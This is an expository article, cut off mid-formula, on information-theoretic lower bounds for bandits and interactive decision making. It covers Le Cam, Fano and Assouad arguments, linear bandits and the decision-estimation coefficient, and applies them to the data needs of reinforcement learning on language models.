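# Information-theoretic lower bounds for interactive learning, and the data needs of reinforcement learning on language models

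## What is counted when a language model learns from rewards?

An information-theoretic lower bound is a mathematical result that gives the minimum number of trials a learning task requires. With fewer trials, every algorithm fails on at least one version of the task, including algorithms that nobody has invented yet and that run on computers of unlimited speed. In interactive learning, the learner chooses its own trials and sees only their results. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor, who sees how a patient responds to the prescribed treatment but never finds out what the other treatments would have done.

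In most of this theory, the learner starts from scratch. Foster and Rakhlin treat reinforcement learning that starts from a powerful pre-trained model as an emerging topic and leave it out. Developers use this kind of learning late in a language model's training, when they score the model's answers and adjust it towards the ones that scored well. Only some of the general bounds carry over to this case, and identifying them requires being clear about what the training does and exactly what is being counted.

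### From prompt to reward

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the response y is complete. The probability of the whole response, π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Reinforcement-learning theorists call π a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability distribution over actions to each situation. The base model, π_ref, is the policy before reward training begins.

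Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward training as a loop. The trainer takes a prompt from a dataset and samples a complete response, called a rollout, from the current model. A scoring procedure gives the rollout a number, the reward. An update to the model's parameters then makes well-scored responses more likely and badly scored ones less likely, and the loop starts again with the changed model. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the base model in memory to measure how far the trained model has drifted from it.

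The score can come from a reward model, which is a second network that developers have fitted to human judgements, or from a program that checks the answer, as is common in mathematics and coding. *F-GRPO* (2026) formalizes the second case. The trainer draws N rollouts for the same prompt, and each earns a high or a low reward (typically 1 against 0 or −1) that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This is called an outcome reward because it scores the finished response and not the individual steps. A prompt's difficulty for the current model then depends only on the probability that a single rollout is correct.

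### Why a whole response counts as one action

The simplest model of learning by trial is the bandit, named after the slot machine. A player faces a row of levers with unknown average payouts and pulls one per round. In a contextual bandit, the player receives information, called the context, before each pull, and the best lever may depend on it. Fine-tuning fits this pattern if the prompt is the context, the entire response is the lever, and the reward is the payout. The number of levers is then enormous, because every possible string of tokens is a separate lever.

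*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes generation at a finer grain, as a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning over many steps. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. The learner already knows where each action leads, because appending "cat" to "the black" always gives "the black cat". In most reinforcement learning it has to discover this, as a robot must learn how it will move when its wheels turn. For text the only unknown is the reward, so fine-tuning is statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit, as *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) points out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies the same fact as the main appeal of the bandit formulation,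 but also notes the drawback that a single reward for an entire response is sparse feedback.

*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects to the simplification of treating a language model as a bandit policy, which maps a prompt straight to a distribution over sentences, because language models work token by token. The paper replaces the reward for the sentence with rewards for single tokens. How the policy builds sentences affects algorithm design and computing time, but it doesn't change the number of scores required, because it adds no new unknown about the world. However, if someone can supply a true score for each token, every rollout brings in more information, and a bound that assumes one score per response no longer applies.

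Practitioners mix the two descriptions. Rafailov and colleagues observe that in the classical recipe, the reward function treats the response as one action and assigns a score only at the last token, while the optimisation proceeds token by token. A more serious problem for the bandit model arises when the system acts on something outside its own text. Lambert singles out tool calls, code execution and web browsing as distinct decisions with different long-term consequences. Nobody can predict what a web page will return, so the transition is no longer known, and the harder theory of multi-step reinforcement learning applies again.

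### One correct answer among a million

The example used from here on is a prompt that calls for an answer of 20 tokens, each either 0 or 1, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible responses. Exactly one is correct and earns a reward of 1; all others earn 0. The base model gives the correct response with probability 1/1,000 and spreads the remaining 99.9% of its probability over wrong ones. Foster and colleagues base one of their lower bounds on a problem of this form, with a single prompt and one hidden response that the base model rarely produces.

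A learner that ignores the base model and tries the strings in random order, without repeating any, needs about 524,000 tries on average and 996,148 for a 95% chance of success. No other strategy that ignores the base model does better, because a score of 0 rules out one string and provides no information about the others.

Sampling from the base model reduces the number of rollouts needed by a factor of roughly 500, because it uses what the model has already learned. An event of probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so a correct response with probability 0.001 takes an average of 1,000 rollouts. The chance that n rollouts include the correct response is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which passes one half at 693 rollouts and 95% at 2,995.

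### What the learner may assume, and when it has succeeded

Real tasks are usually easier than blind search because the score of one response gives the learner information about others. Theorists express this with a function class F, the set of reward functions, value functions or policies among which the learner searches. In the example, F contains 1,048,576 reward functions, each giving a reward of 1 to a single string. Suppose the reward were instead the share of the 20 tokens that match the correct answer. The class would be the same size, but 21 queries would be enough to find the right function. The learner could score any string, then flip its tokens one at a time and see whether each flip raises or lowers the score. The size of a class therefore does not by itself determine how much data the learner needs.

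Most results also assume realizability, which means that the class contains the truth:

r⋆ ∈ F, where r⋆ is the true average reward.

Wang, Hong and Wang (*When Greedy Sampling Explores*, 2026) state the assumption for a finite class of reward functions, while Foster and colleagues state it for policies and require the class to contain the optimal one. Both versions are hard to verify in a real training run. The assumption does not weaken lower bounds, because a task that is hard for a learner with the right class is at least as hard for one without that guarantee.

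Success has two common definitions. Write J(π) for the average reward of a policy over prompts and responses, and J(π⋆) for the best achievable value. The first definition, PAC learning (for "probably approximately correct"), asks for a final policy π̂ such that

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The smallest number of samples that secures this is the sample complexity. The second definition adds up the losses along the way. Regret after T rounds is

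Reg(T) = Σ [J(π⋆) − J(π_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T,

where π_t is the policy in use at round t. A hospital has reason to care about regret, because each poor treatment harms a patient. Most fine-tuning is closer to PAC learning: bad rollouts go into the bin and users meet only the final model. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that regret guarantees convert into PAC guarantees under suitable conditions. The simplest conversion releases one of the T policies at random, with an average shortfall of Reg(T)/T. If regret grows like √T, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√T, and halving ε takes four times as many rounds.

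### Staying close to the base model

Many training recipes do not maximise reward alone. They subtract a penalty for drifting from the base model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π,

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that the base model rarely gives. With a weight β > 0 on the penalty, the KL-regularised objective is

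J_β(π) = J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Wang and colleagues write the same objective with η = 1/β, so a large η in their formulas means a weak penalty. Its maximiser has a closed form,

π⋆_β(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r⋆(x, y)/β),

which takes the base model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. A response to which the base model gives no probability at all stays at zero.

How far the optimal policy departs from the base model is the business of the coverage coefficient,

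C_cov = largest value of π⋆_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and responses.

Foster and colleagues informally interpret it as the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a high reward by chance. It never exceeds exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward. The running example shows how much these formulas depend on β.

| β | Optimal probability of the correct response | Coverage coefficient | Ceiling exp(1/β) |
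| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0027 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.129 | 129 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 0.957 | 957 | 22,026 |
| no penalty | 1 | 1,000 | none |

At β = 1 the optimal policy is still wrong more than 99% of the time, and the base model is already within 0.001 of the best value of J_β, so reaching an accuracy of ε = 0.01 on that task requires no reward data. A policy that always answers correctly has a KL divergence of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 from the base model. At β = 0.2 it therefore incurs a penalty of 1.38 for a reward of 1, and scores worse than the untrained base model. Interpreting a bound for the regularised objective thus requires knowing how large β is. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as training has moved from human feedback to checkable answers, and that many recipes for reasoning models switch them off, which makes the last row the relevant one for those recipes.

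### Prompts, samples, scores and labels

"Data" is ambiguous in this field. Foster and colleagues separately count the prompts a training run receives, the responses the learner samples from a model, and the reward queries, each of which returns a score for one response. Sample complexity here is the number of reward queries, and the number of sampled responses is a proxy for computing time.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes training on 20,000 examples per task, with eight rollouts per prompt and rule-based rewards that rely on reference labels. One pass over a task's examples therefore produces 160,000 rollouts and 160,000 reward queries but needs only 20,000 labels, because once a person has written down the correct answer to a problem, it can be used to score any number of attempts.

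The number of sampled responses equals the number of reward queries in that run because the trainer scores every rollout, but the two counts can differ. Suppose that in the running example the learner knew that the correct answer was one of 16 listed strings. It could then identify the answer with at most 15 reward queries. But if it could obtain a response only by sampling from the base model, it would still have to draw about 1,000 rollouts on average before the correct one appeared. The results on whether reward training can reach answers that the base model almost never gives depend on this difference between the two counts.

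Human labels need a separate column again. In training from human feedback, people usually compare two responses rather than score one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Wang and colleagues and many others use, the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−[r⋆(x, y₁) − r⋆(x, y₂)])).

With rewards of 1 and 0, a comparison between the correct string and a wrong one favours the correct string only 73% of the time, and a comparison between two wrong strings is equally likely to favour either. Developers fit the reward model to such comparisons and can then query it as often as they like, but these queries give them more information only about the reward model, not about what people want. When the reward model runs on the developer's own machines, querying it takes only computation, and the scarce data are the human comparisons used to fit it.

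An algorithm can also make poor use of the rewards it receives. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for reasoning tasks, compares each rollout's score with the average for its group. With groups of eight in the running example, 99.2% of groups contain no correct response. Every score in these groups equals the average, so the reward produces no update. The first correct response appears after about 125 groups on average. The update then makes that response somewhat more likely, and sampling continues. A learner given the information that exactly one response is correct could stop at the first success, so the additional rollouts are due to the method and not required by any information-theoretic bound.

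### What a minimax lower bound claims

A minimax lower bound of n reward queries applies to a class of problems. It means that for every algorithm that uses fewer than n queries, the class contains at least one problem on which the algorithm misses the target accuracy ε with probability greater than δ. That problem may differ from one algorithm to the next. The bound is informative because it requires one algorithm to handle the whole class. If the class held only one problem, the bound would be worthless, since an algorithm that always tries the string 0110…1 first needs only one query when that string is correct.

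Widening or narrowing the class to reflect what the learner knows changes the bound, even though the task stays the same. If any of the 1,048,576 strings might be correct and the base model offers no guidance, the learner needs on the order of a million queries. Suppose instead the learner knows that the base model gives the correct string a probability of at least 1/1,000. Probabilities sum to 1, so at most 1,000 strings can meet that condition, and a learner able to list them needs no more than 1,000 queries. If exactly 1,000 strings tie at 1/1,000, every method needs at least about 500 queries on average.

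The bound describes the worst case, so a particular problem may be easier. *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making* (Wagenmaker and Foster, 2023) calls worst-case measures "inherently pessimistic" and cites earlier work in which algorithms with the best worst-case guarantee were arbitrarily far from the best on easier problems. In a plain bandit with A levers, for example, worst-case regret over T rounds grows like √(AT). On a fixed problem where each inferior lever falls short of the best one by a gap Δ, a good algorithm's regret grows only like log(T)/Δ, summed over the inferior levers. For ten levers, a million rounds and gaps of 0.5, these expressions come to about 3,200 and 250, ignoring constants.

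## How can one prove that no algorithm could learn from fewer trials?

The usual proof of a minimax lower bound compares a few versions of the task that call for different answers but produce almost the same data. An algorithm can distinguish the versions only through the data, so it behaves almost the same way on all of them, and an answer that suits one version is wrong for another. This argument applies even to algorithms that nobody has written yet, which could not be ruled out by testing algorithms one at a time.

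Statisticians have three standard ways of choosing the versions, named after Lucien Le Cam, Robert Fano and Patrice Assouad. They used all three on passively collected data long before anyone applied them to learners that pick their own trials. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) derives all three from a single theorem that also covers interactive learners.

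### Two problems that look alike

Le Cam's two-point method uses two versions of the task, θ₀ and θ₁. Write L(θ, a) for the loss from giving the answer a when the truth is θ, and suppose no answer is good for both:

L(θ₀, a) + L(θ₁, a) ≥ 2Δ for every answer a.

Let P₀ and P₁ be the probability distributions of the complete data under the two versions. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one event. It is 0 when the data look identical and 1 when a single look at the data settles the matter. Every algorithm then has

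expected loss on the worse version ≥ Δ · (1 − TV(P₀, P₁)).

The reason is short. The two distributions overlap by an amount 1 − TV. On data in the overlap, the algorithm gives the same answer whichever version is true, and the two losses add up to at least 2Δ. Averaging over the two versions leaves Δ for each unit of overlap. (Chen and colleagues' general theorem yields the same formula with Δ/2 in place of Δ.)

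Total variation is awkward to compute for many trials, so provers usually work with the KL divergence, here between two distributions of data and not between two policies. If the trials are independent, n of them have n times the divergence of one. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality turns this total into a statement about errors. For any event E,

P₀(E does not happen) + P₁(E) ≥ ½ · exp(−KL(P₀ ‖ P₁)).

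If E is the event that the algorithm decides for θ₀, the left-hand side is the sum of its two error probabilities.

Suppose that a model's success rate on some kind of problem is either 0.50 or 0.55, and a tester wants to know which. The divergence per trial is

0.5 · log(0.50/0.55) + 0.5 · log(0.50/0.45) ≈ 0.0050 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms (one bit is 0.69 nats). To keep both errors below 5%, the tester needs their sum to be below 0.10, which requires exp(−0.0050 · n) to fall below 0.20. That happens at about 320 trials. No test does it with fewer.

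The true requirement is higher: the best test needs about 1,080 trials by the usual normal approximation. Much of the difference comes from the Bretagnolle–Huber step. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) studies an inequality, also due to Le Cam, that measures overlap by the average of √(P₁/P₀) instead of the KL divergence. This inequality raises the bound in this example to about 660 trials. It improves the exponent by close to a factor of two whenever the two success rates are similar and the number of trials is fixed in advance.

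Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), is another common choice. The course notes *Lecture 8* compare it with Bretagnolle–Huber and find it tighter for small divergences and less accurate for large ones. Pinsker's gives no useful bound once the divergence exceeds 2 nats, here after about 400 trials. So it cannot show that an error of 0.1% requires more than about 400 trials, whereas Bretagnolle–Huber gives a lower bound of about 1,100.

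For success rates near one half, the divergence is roughly twice the square of their difference, so halving the difference to 0.025 raises the bound from 320 to about 1,290. Two-point arguments produce the factor 1/ε² that appears in most of the results below. They account for the noise that hides a small difference, but not for the number of other possibilities the learner must also exclude.

### Many candidates

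Fano's method uses m versions of the task, each pair of them separated by 2Δ in the same sense. Draw one at random, call it θ, and let Y be the data. The mutual information I(θ; Y) measures how much the data reveal about which version was drawn. It is zero if they reveal nothing and log m if they identify the version exactly. For every algorithm,

expected loss on the worst version ≥ Δ · (1 − (I(θ; Y) + log 2) / log m).

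In the simplest case the learner must identify θ, and the bracketed expression is a lower bound on its error probability. The learner fails unless the data provide most of the log m nats needed to tell one candidate from all the others.

The 20-token example has m = 1,048,576 possible correct strings, so log m is 20 bits. An error probability of at most 5% requires 0.95 × 20 − 1 = 18 bits. If every score cut the list of candidates in half, 18 queries would provide them. But a score of 0 removes a single string. After n different queries, the learner has found the string with probability n/m and has otherwise only shortened the list, so the information gained is

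(n/m) · log m + (1 − n/m) · log(m / (m − n)).

This reaches 18 bits at about 925,000 queries, reasonably close to the 996,148 that direct counting gives. The passive formula applies even though the learner chooses its queries, because every score before the first success is 0 and a list of queries fixed in advance would therefore work equally well.

Fano's method thus separates the amount of information a learner needs from the rate at which trials supply it. The amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The needle-in-a-haystack problem takes many trials because each one supplies little information.

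### Many small decisions

Assouad's lemma fits tasks that consist of d separate yes-or-no questions. The versions are the corners of a cube, θ ∈ {−1, +1}ᵈ, and the loss is a sum of d parts, one for each coordinate. Call two corners neighbours if they differ in a single coordinate j, and suppose that no answer does well on part j for both neighbours, so that the two losses on that part add up to at least 2Δ. Then

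expected loss on the worst corner ≥ d · Δ · (1 − TV(P_θ, P_θ′)), using the pair of neighbours that is easiest to tell apart.

Assouad's proof applies Le Cam's argument once along each of the d directions and adds up the results. Suppose that 20 tokens are each either right or wrong, and that the data leave a total variation distance of 0.5 between any two strings that differ in one token. Even the best method then gets each token wrong with an average probability of at least 25%, so the expected number of wrong tokens is at least five out of 20. Fano's method needs candidates that are all far apart. In Assouad's construction, mistaking a candidate for its neighbour may add very little loss, and the total becomes serious only because the learner is unsure about so many coordinates at once.

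### When the learner chooses its own data

When the learner is interactive, we can't multiply the divergence for one trial by n to get the divergence for n trials. The learner's fiftieth choice depends on the first 49 results, so the trials aren't independent, and the algorithm may move towards decisions that reveal more information. Chen and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty in extending the classical methods to interactive learning, because the amount of information depends on the algorithm.

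The remedy is to write out the probability of everything that happened. Let ν and λ be two bandit problems, with reward distributions ν_a and λ_a for each arm a. An algorithm plays T rounds, choosing arms a₁, …, a_T and receiving rewards r₁, …, r_T. As *Adaptive Online Experimental Design for Causal Discovery* (2024) sets it out for sequences of experiments, the probability of this history under ν is a product with two factors per round:

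P_ν(history) = Π_t π_t(a_t | earlier choices and rewards) · ν_{a_t}(r_t).

The first factor describes how the algorithm picks its next arm, and the second describes how the world responds. Under λ, the first factor is the same, because the algorithm sees only the history and doesn't know which problem it faces. Dividing one probability by the other therefore cancels every factor that involves the algorithm:

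log [P_ν(history) / P_λ(history)] = Σ_t log [ν_{a_t}(r_t) / λ_{a_t}(r_t)].

Now average both sides over histories generated under ν. Each time the algorithm picks arm a, the corresponding term has the average value KL(ν_a ‖ λ_a). With N_a for the number of times that the algorithm picks arm a, the result is the divergence decomposition:

KL(P_ν ‖ P_λ) = Σ_a E_ν[N_a] · KL(ν_a ‖ λ_a).

Balsubramani proves that this holds exactly even if the algorithm chooses when to stop, as long as the expected stopping time is finite. The algorithm can use any rule for choosing arms based on past rewards. An arm with the same reward distribution in both problems contributes nothing, however often the learner pulls it.

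The average pull counts in the formula all refer to ν, the first of the two problems. *Gaussian-Width Bounds for Offline-to-Online Linear Bandits* (2026) points out that this follows from the order of the two arguments of the KL divergence. Having the counts refer to ν is very useful in proofs, because one can first consider how the algorithm behaves on ν, note which arms it rarely pulls, and only then construct λ by changing one of those arms.

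### A bandit with A arms

A learner faces 100 arms with unknown success rates and must return one whose rate is within ε = 0.04 of the best. In problem ν, arm 1 succeeds 55% of the time and the other 99 succeed 50% of the time, so the learner must return arm 1. For each other arm i, an alternative problem λ changes only arm i's success rate, raising it to 60%. In that problem, the learner must return arm i.

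Suppose some algorithm tests arm 37 only 20 times on average on ν. The prover chooses the alternative in which arm 37 is best. Only arm 37 differs between the two problems, so the total divergence is 20 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.41 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then implies that the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.33, so the algorithm fails on one of the problems at least 16% of the time.

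To keep both errors below 5%, the algorithm must test arm 37 at least 79 times on average. The same holds for each of the 99 arms that look inferior, because each has its own alternative. The total is therefore at least 99 × 79, or about 7,800 reward queries. In general, with success rates near one half and a permitted error δ, this argument gives approximately

(A − 1) · log(1/(4δ)) / (8ε²) reward queries,

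where 2ε is the amount by which the alternative raises an arm. An existing algorithm called Median Elimination, which repeatedly discards the worse half of the arms, matches this rate up to a constant factor, as Maiti, Xu and Jamieson (2026), in *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, note.

Another way to prove a lower bound is to choose the alternative problem at random. Maiti and colleagues describe a family of problems in which one of the A arms, chosen at random, has an average reward of 10ε and the others have 0. If the number of samples is below a small constant times A/ε², the arm that a deterministic algorithm returns has an expected reward of at most 7ε. This also holds for randomized algorithms, because a randomized algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones, and the bound applies to each of them under the same distribution of problems.

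The same idea proves the √(AT) growth of worst-case regret. Let the rewards have Gaussian noise with variance 1, and let arm 1 have mean Δ and all others mean 0. Among the other A − 1 arms, at least one receives no more than T/(A − 1) pulls on average. The prover raises the mean of that arm to 2Δ, which creates a total divergence of at most 2Δ²T/(A − 1). If the learner pulls arm 1 in fewer than half of the rounds, it loses at least ΔT/2 in the first problem. If it pulls arm 1 in more than half, it loses at least ΔT/2 in the second. Bretagnolle–Huber then gives

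sum of the two regrets ≥ (ΔT/4) · exp(−2Δ²T/(A − 1)).

A larger Δ increases the regret from each mistake but also makes mistakes easier to notice. Setting Δ = ½√((A − 1)/T) gives a regret of at least √((A − 1)T)/27 on one of the two problems. With ten arms and a million rounds, this bound is about 110. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, list √(AT) as the optimal rate for this setting.

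The slower, logarithmic growth of regret on a fixed problem comes from the same decomposition. An algorithm that performs well on every problem must rarely mistake λ for ν, because that mistake adds regret proportional to T. The probability of the mistake must shrink roughly like 1/T, which takes about log T nats. The number of times the algorithm must pull each inferior arm is therefore about log T divided by that arm's divergence from the best mean. This formula describes very large T. In Balsubramani's tests on movie ratings, algorithms that are optimal for very large T stayed below the formula's limit at every horizon tested, so it shouldn't be read as a minimum for runs of practical length.

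### Linear bandits and the missing factor of d

The arms so far were unrelated. In a linear bandit they share structure: a list of d numbers describes each action a, and the average reward is a weighted sum,

⟨a, θ⟩ = a₁θ₁ + … + a_dθ_d,

with unknown weights θ. The learner may have infinitely many actions, but it has only d unknowns. Let the available actions be all vectors of length at most 1, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The divergence decomposition becomes

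KL(P_θ ‖ P_θ′) = ½ · E_θ[Σ_t ⟨a_t, θ − θ′⟩²].

A two-point argument starts from θ = 0. The T actions have a total squared length of at most T, and this is spread over d perpendicular directions, so at least one direction u receives no more than T/d. The prover places the alternatives at +2εu and −2εu. An ε-optimal answer must point clearly along u in one case and clearly against it in the other. An algorithm running on θ = 0 gives at least one of these two answers with probability ½ or less. The divergence from θ = 0 to either alternative is at most 2ε²T/d, and a success probability of 1 − δ on the neglected alternative then requires

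T ≥ d · log(1/(4δ(1 − δ))) / (4ε²).

*Gaussian-Width Bounds for Offline-to-Online Linear Bandits* proves a bound of this kind for action sets of any shape, including cases where the learner starts with some earlier data. The factor d comes from the need to explore, because a good action could lie in any direction the learner neglects, just as any of the untested arms above could be a good one.

The true rate on this action set is d²/ε². Proving it requires making all d coordinates uncertain at once, which is the setting of Assouad's lemma. Let each coordinate of θ be either +8ε/√d or −8ε/√d, so that θ always has length 8ε and only the signs are unknown. An action loses at least 4ε/d for each coordinate with the wrong sign, so an action with a quarter of its signs wrong loses at least ε.

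Now compare two neighbours, which differ in the sign of one coordinate j. The difference between them has a squared size of 256ε²/d. The learner also has to divide its attention among d coordinates, so the average coordinate receives at most T/d of the total squared length. Multiplying the two, the average divergence between neighbours is at most

½ · (256ε²/d) · (T/d) = 128ε²T/d².

Pinsker's inequality implies that the average total variation distance is below one half when T is at most d²/(256ε²). For any such T, every algorithm gets at least a quarter of the signs wrong on average, and falls short of the best action by at least ε on some corner of the cube.

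One power of d comes from T/d, the share of the sampling effort that each coordinate receives, and was already present in the two-point argument. The other comes from the smaller size of each coordinate. When only one direction is in doubt, the whole difference of order ε can lie along it, which makes it relatively easy to detect. When d signs are in doubt and matter only jointly, the squared difference along each coordinate is smaller by a factor of d, so the learner has to measure each one correspondingly more precisely. For d = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the two-point bound is about 41,500 samples and the bound from the cube is about 390,000, even though the cube bound has a much worse constant.

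Fano's method leads to the same two factors. There are 2ᵈ sign patterns, so the learner needs on the order of d nats to identify most of the signs. While it doesn't know the direction of θ, a typical action is almost perpendicular to θ, and one trial supplies only about ε²/d nats. At that rate, it needs on the order of d²/ε² trials. The proof is difficult because an adaptive learner can find out roughly where θ points and then choose better-aligned actions, which supply up to the order of ε² nats each. Assuming this higher rate for every trial gives the weaker bound of d/ε² again. Chen and colleagues therefore bound the information accumulated over all T rounds, using earlier calculations of how it grows, and recover the shortfall of order d/√T that corresponds to d²/ε² samples. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) reaches the matching regret bound, of order d√T, by bounding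 the information coordinate by coordinate for a randomly chosen corner of a cube.

Similar bounds hold without Gaussian noise. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives a version for rewards that are either 0 or 1. The actions are the corners of a cube, {−1, +1}ᵈ, and the success probability is δ + ⟨a, μ⟩. Here δ is a baseline success rate of at most one third, and the coordinates of μ are very small. For some choice of the signs of μ, the regret after K rounds is at least d√(Kδ)/(8√2), which is half of what a learner would lose by choosing all its signs at random. *Invariance-Based Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2026) outlines how proofs for this action set work. They count the coordinates whose sign was wrong in more than half of the rounds, and for each coordinate they compare the problem with the one obtained by flipping that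 coordinate's sign.

The missing factor affects more than this one example. The decision-estimation coefficient, a general measure of the difficulty of interactive problems, extends the two-point method. Foster, Kakade and colleagues use it to obtain a lower bound of √(dT) for linear bandits, but the optimal regret is d√T. Chen and colleagues attribute one factor of √d in the optimal rate to exploration, which the coefficient captures, and the other to estimation, which it misses.

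### How the rate depends on the available actions

Linear rewards alone do not make the required number of trials quadratic in d. An ordinary bandit with d arms is also a linear bandit, in which each action is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the number of trials it requires grows only like d/ε². It requires fewer because the learner has to find just one good coordinate, whereas on the ball or the cube it has to get most of the coordinates right.

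Maiti and colleagues work out the intermediate cases. In one, the learner chooses an arm in each of m bandits at once and observes only the noisy sum of the rewards. With d_j arms in bandit j, every algorithm needs on the order of (Σ_j √d_j)²/ε² samples. In the hard family, each bandit has one good arm, whose advantage over the other arms is proportional to √d_j. These advantages add up to ε, and the proportions make all the bandits equally hard. The following table applies their rates, without constants or logarithmic factors, to d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1.

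| What the learner chooses | Order of the lower bound | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of 1,000 arms | d/ε² | 100,000 |
| One of 50 arms in each of 20 bandits | (Σ_j √d_j)²/ε² | 2,000,000 |
| Any 20 of 1,000 items | 20·d/ε² | 2,000,000 |
| A sign for each of 1,000 coordinates, or any vector of length at most 1 | d²/ε² | 100,000,000 |

The second row has 50²⁰ possible combinations, far too many to try, but its bound is only 20 times that of the first row. A response with 20 positions and 50 options for each would have the same structure if its reward were the sum of separate contributions from the positions, which is not the case in the problem where only one string is correct.

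For all the action sets in the table, a learner that fixes its entire list of trials in advance does as well as one that adapts, to within logarithmic factors. Adapting can help more on a set that Maiti and colleagues construct from k separate balls, each in its own d-dimensional space, where d ≤ k ≤ d². A fixed plan must be able to find the best action in any ball, which takes on the order of kd²/ε² samples. An adaptive learner first estimates only the value of the best action in each ball, which takes about d/ε² samples per ball (apart from a logarithmic factor). It samples random directions several times each, squares the average rewards and combines them, without finding out which direction is best. It then uses a further d²/ε² samples on the most promising ball. With d = 100 and k = 1,000, and again ignoring constants, adapting reduces the total from 10,000,000/ε² to about 700,000/ε².

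## Is there one measure of how hard an interactive problem is?

Every bound in the previous section needed its own family of hard problems, which takes ingenuity to find. For learning from passively collected examples, theorists have long had general measures of difficulty, such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which they can compute for a function class without designing a new proof. Foster, Kakade and colleagues proposed a counterpart for learners that choose their own data, the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC). If the DEC is large, every algorithm performs badly on some problem in the class, but if it is small and the class is not too hard to estimate, a single general-purpose algorithm performs well.

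### Loss, information and the price between them

In this theory, a "model" is a candidate description of the environment, not a language model. Given a decision a, model M specifies a probability distribution M(a) over everything the learner then observes, including the reward. The function class F is the set of models the learner considers possible. Under M, the loss L(M, a) of decision a is the average reward of the best decision minus the average reward of a.

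The definition compares the models in F with a reference model M₀, which stands for the learner's current guess about the environment:

dec_γ(F, M₀) = min over p, max over M in F, of E_{a∼p}[ L(M, a) − γ · H²(M(a), M₀(a)) ].

The learner first chooses p, a probability distribution over decisions. An opponent who knows p then chooses the true model M. The expression in brackets, averaged over decisions drawn from p, is the learner's loss minus γ times the information that the decision provides. The opponent wants a model under which the learner loses a lot and sees little evidence that the guess M₀ is wrong, so the learner wants a p under which any model that causes a large loss would also produce data that quickly reveal the error in M₀. The number γ sets how much loss the learner will accept for one unit of information. The DEC of the whole class, dec_γ(F), is the value for the worst reference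 model.

The squared Hellinger distance H² measures the information:

H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))², summed over all possible observations x.

The squared Hellinger distance between P and Q is 0 if they are identical and 2 if no observation is possible under both. For success rates of 0.50 and 0.55 it is 0.0025, about half their KL divergence of 0.0050. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when an observation is possible under one model but not the other.

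For a bandit with A arms, let every arm succeed half the time under M₀. Under the alternative M_i, arm i succeeds with probability ½ + Δ. Pulling arm i then provides about Δ² units of information, and pulling any other arm provides none and loses Δ. If the opponent picks i at random, the learner's choice of p makes no difference to the averages, and

dec_γ ≥ Δ(1 − 1/A) − γΔ²/A, approximately.

The opponent's best choice is Δ ≈ A/(2γ), which gives a DEC of about A/(4γ) when γ is much larger than A. No opponent can do better, because the learner can choose each arm with the probability that it is the best one. Foster, Kakade and colleagues show that this strategy, called probability matching, keeps the DEC at or below A/(4γ).

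### From the coefficient to regret

The lower bound of Foster, Kakade and colleagues holds for any class of models. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, every algorithm has, on some model in F,

Reg(T) ≥ max over γ of min{ dec_γ(F) · T, γ }.

In the exact statement, the opponent may choose only models whose best reward is not much higher than the best reward under M₀. For the bandit, dec_γ · T is of order AT/γ, which equals γ when γ = √(AT). This gives the familiar regret of order √(AT) without a separate argument about neglected arms.

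The matching algorithm is Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D). In each round, it

1. computes an estimate M̂_t of the true model from all earlier decisions and observations,
2. solves the min–max problem with M̂_t as the reference model, which gives a distribution p_t, and
3. draws a decision from p_t and adds the new observation to the data.

A simpler algorithm would take the best decision under M̂_t, but it might never try the decisions that could correct its estimate.

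The proof of the upper bound takes only a few lines. Subtract γ · H² from the loss in round t and add it back, where H² now compares the true model with the estimate. The loss minus γ · H² averages at most dec_γ, because the true model is one of those that the opponent could have chosen. Adding up all T rounds gives

Reg(T) ≤ dec_γ · T + γ · Est,

where Est is the total squared Hellinger error of the estimates. If F is finite, the learner can use as its estimate an average of all the models, weighted by how well each has predicted the data so far. Est is then at most log |F| on average, where |F| is the number of models in F. Because such an estimate is a mixture, the DEC in this bound must allow mixtures of models as references.

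Another version of the bound replaces log |F| with the logarithm of the number of decisions that could be optimal (and computes the DEC for a class that includes all mixtures). For ten arms and a million rounds it gives

10,000,000/(4γ) + γ · log 10,

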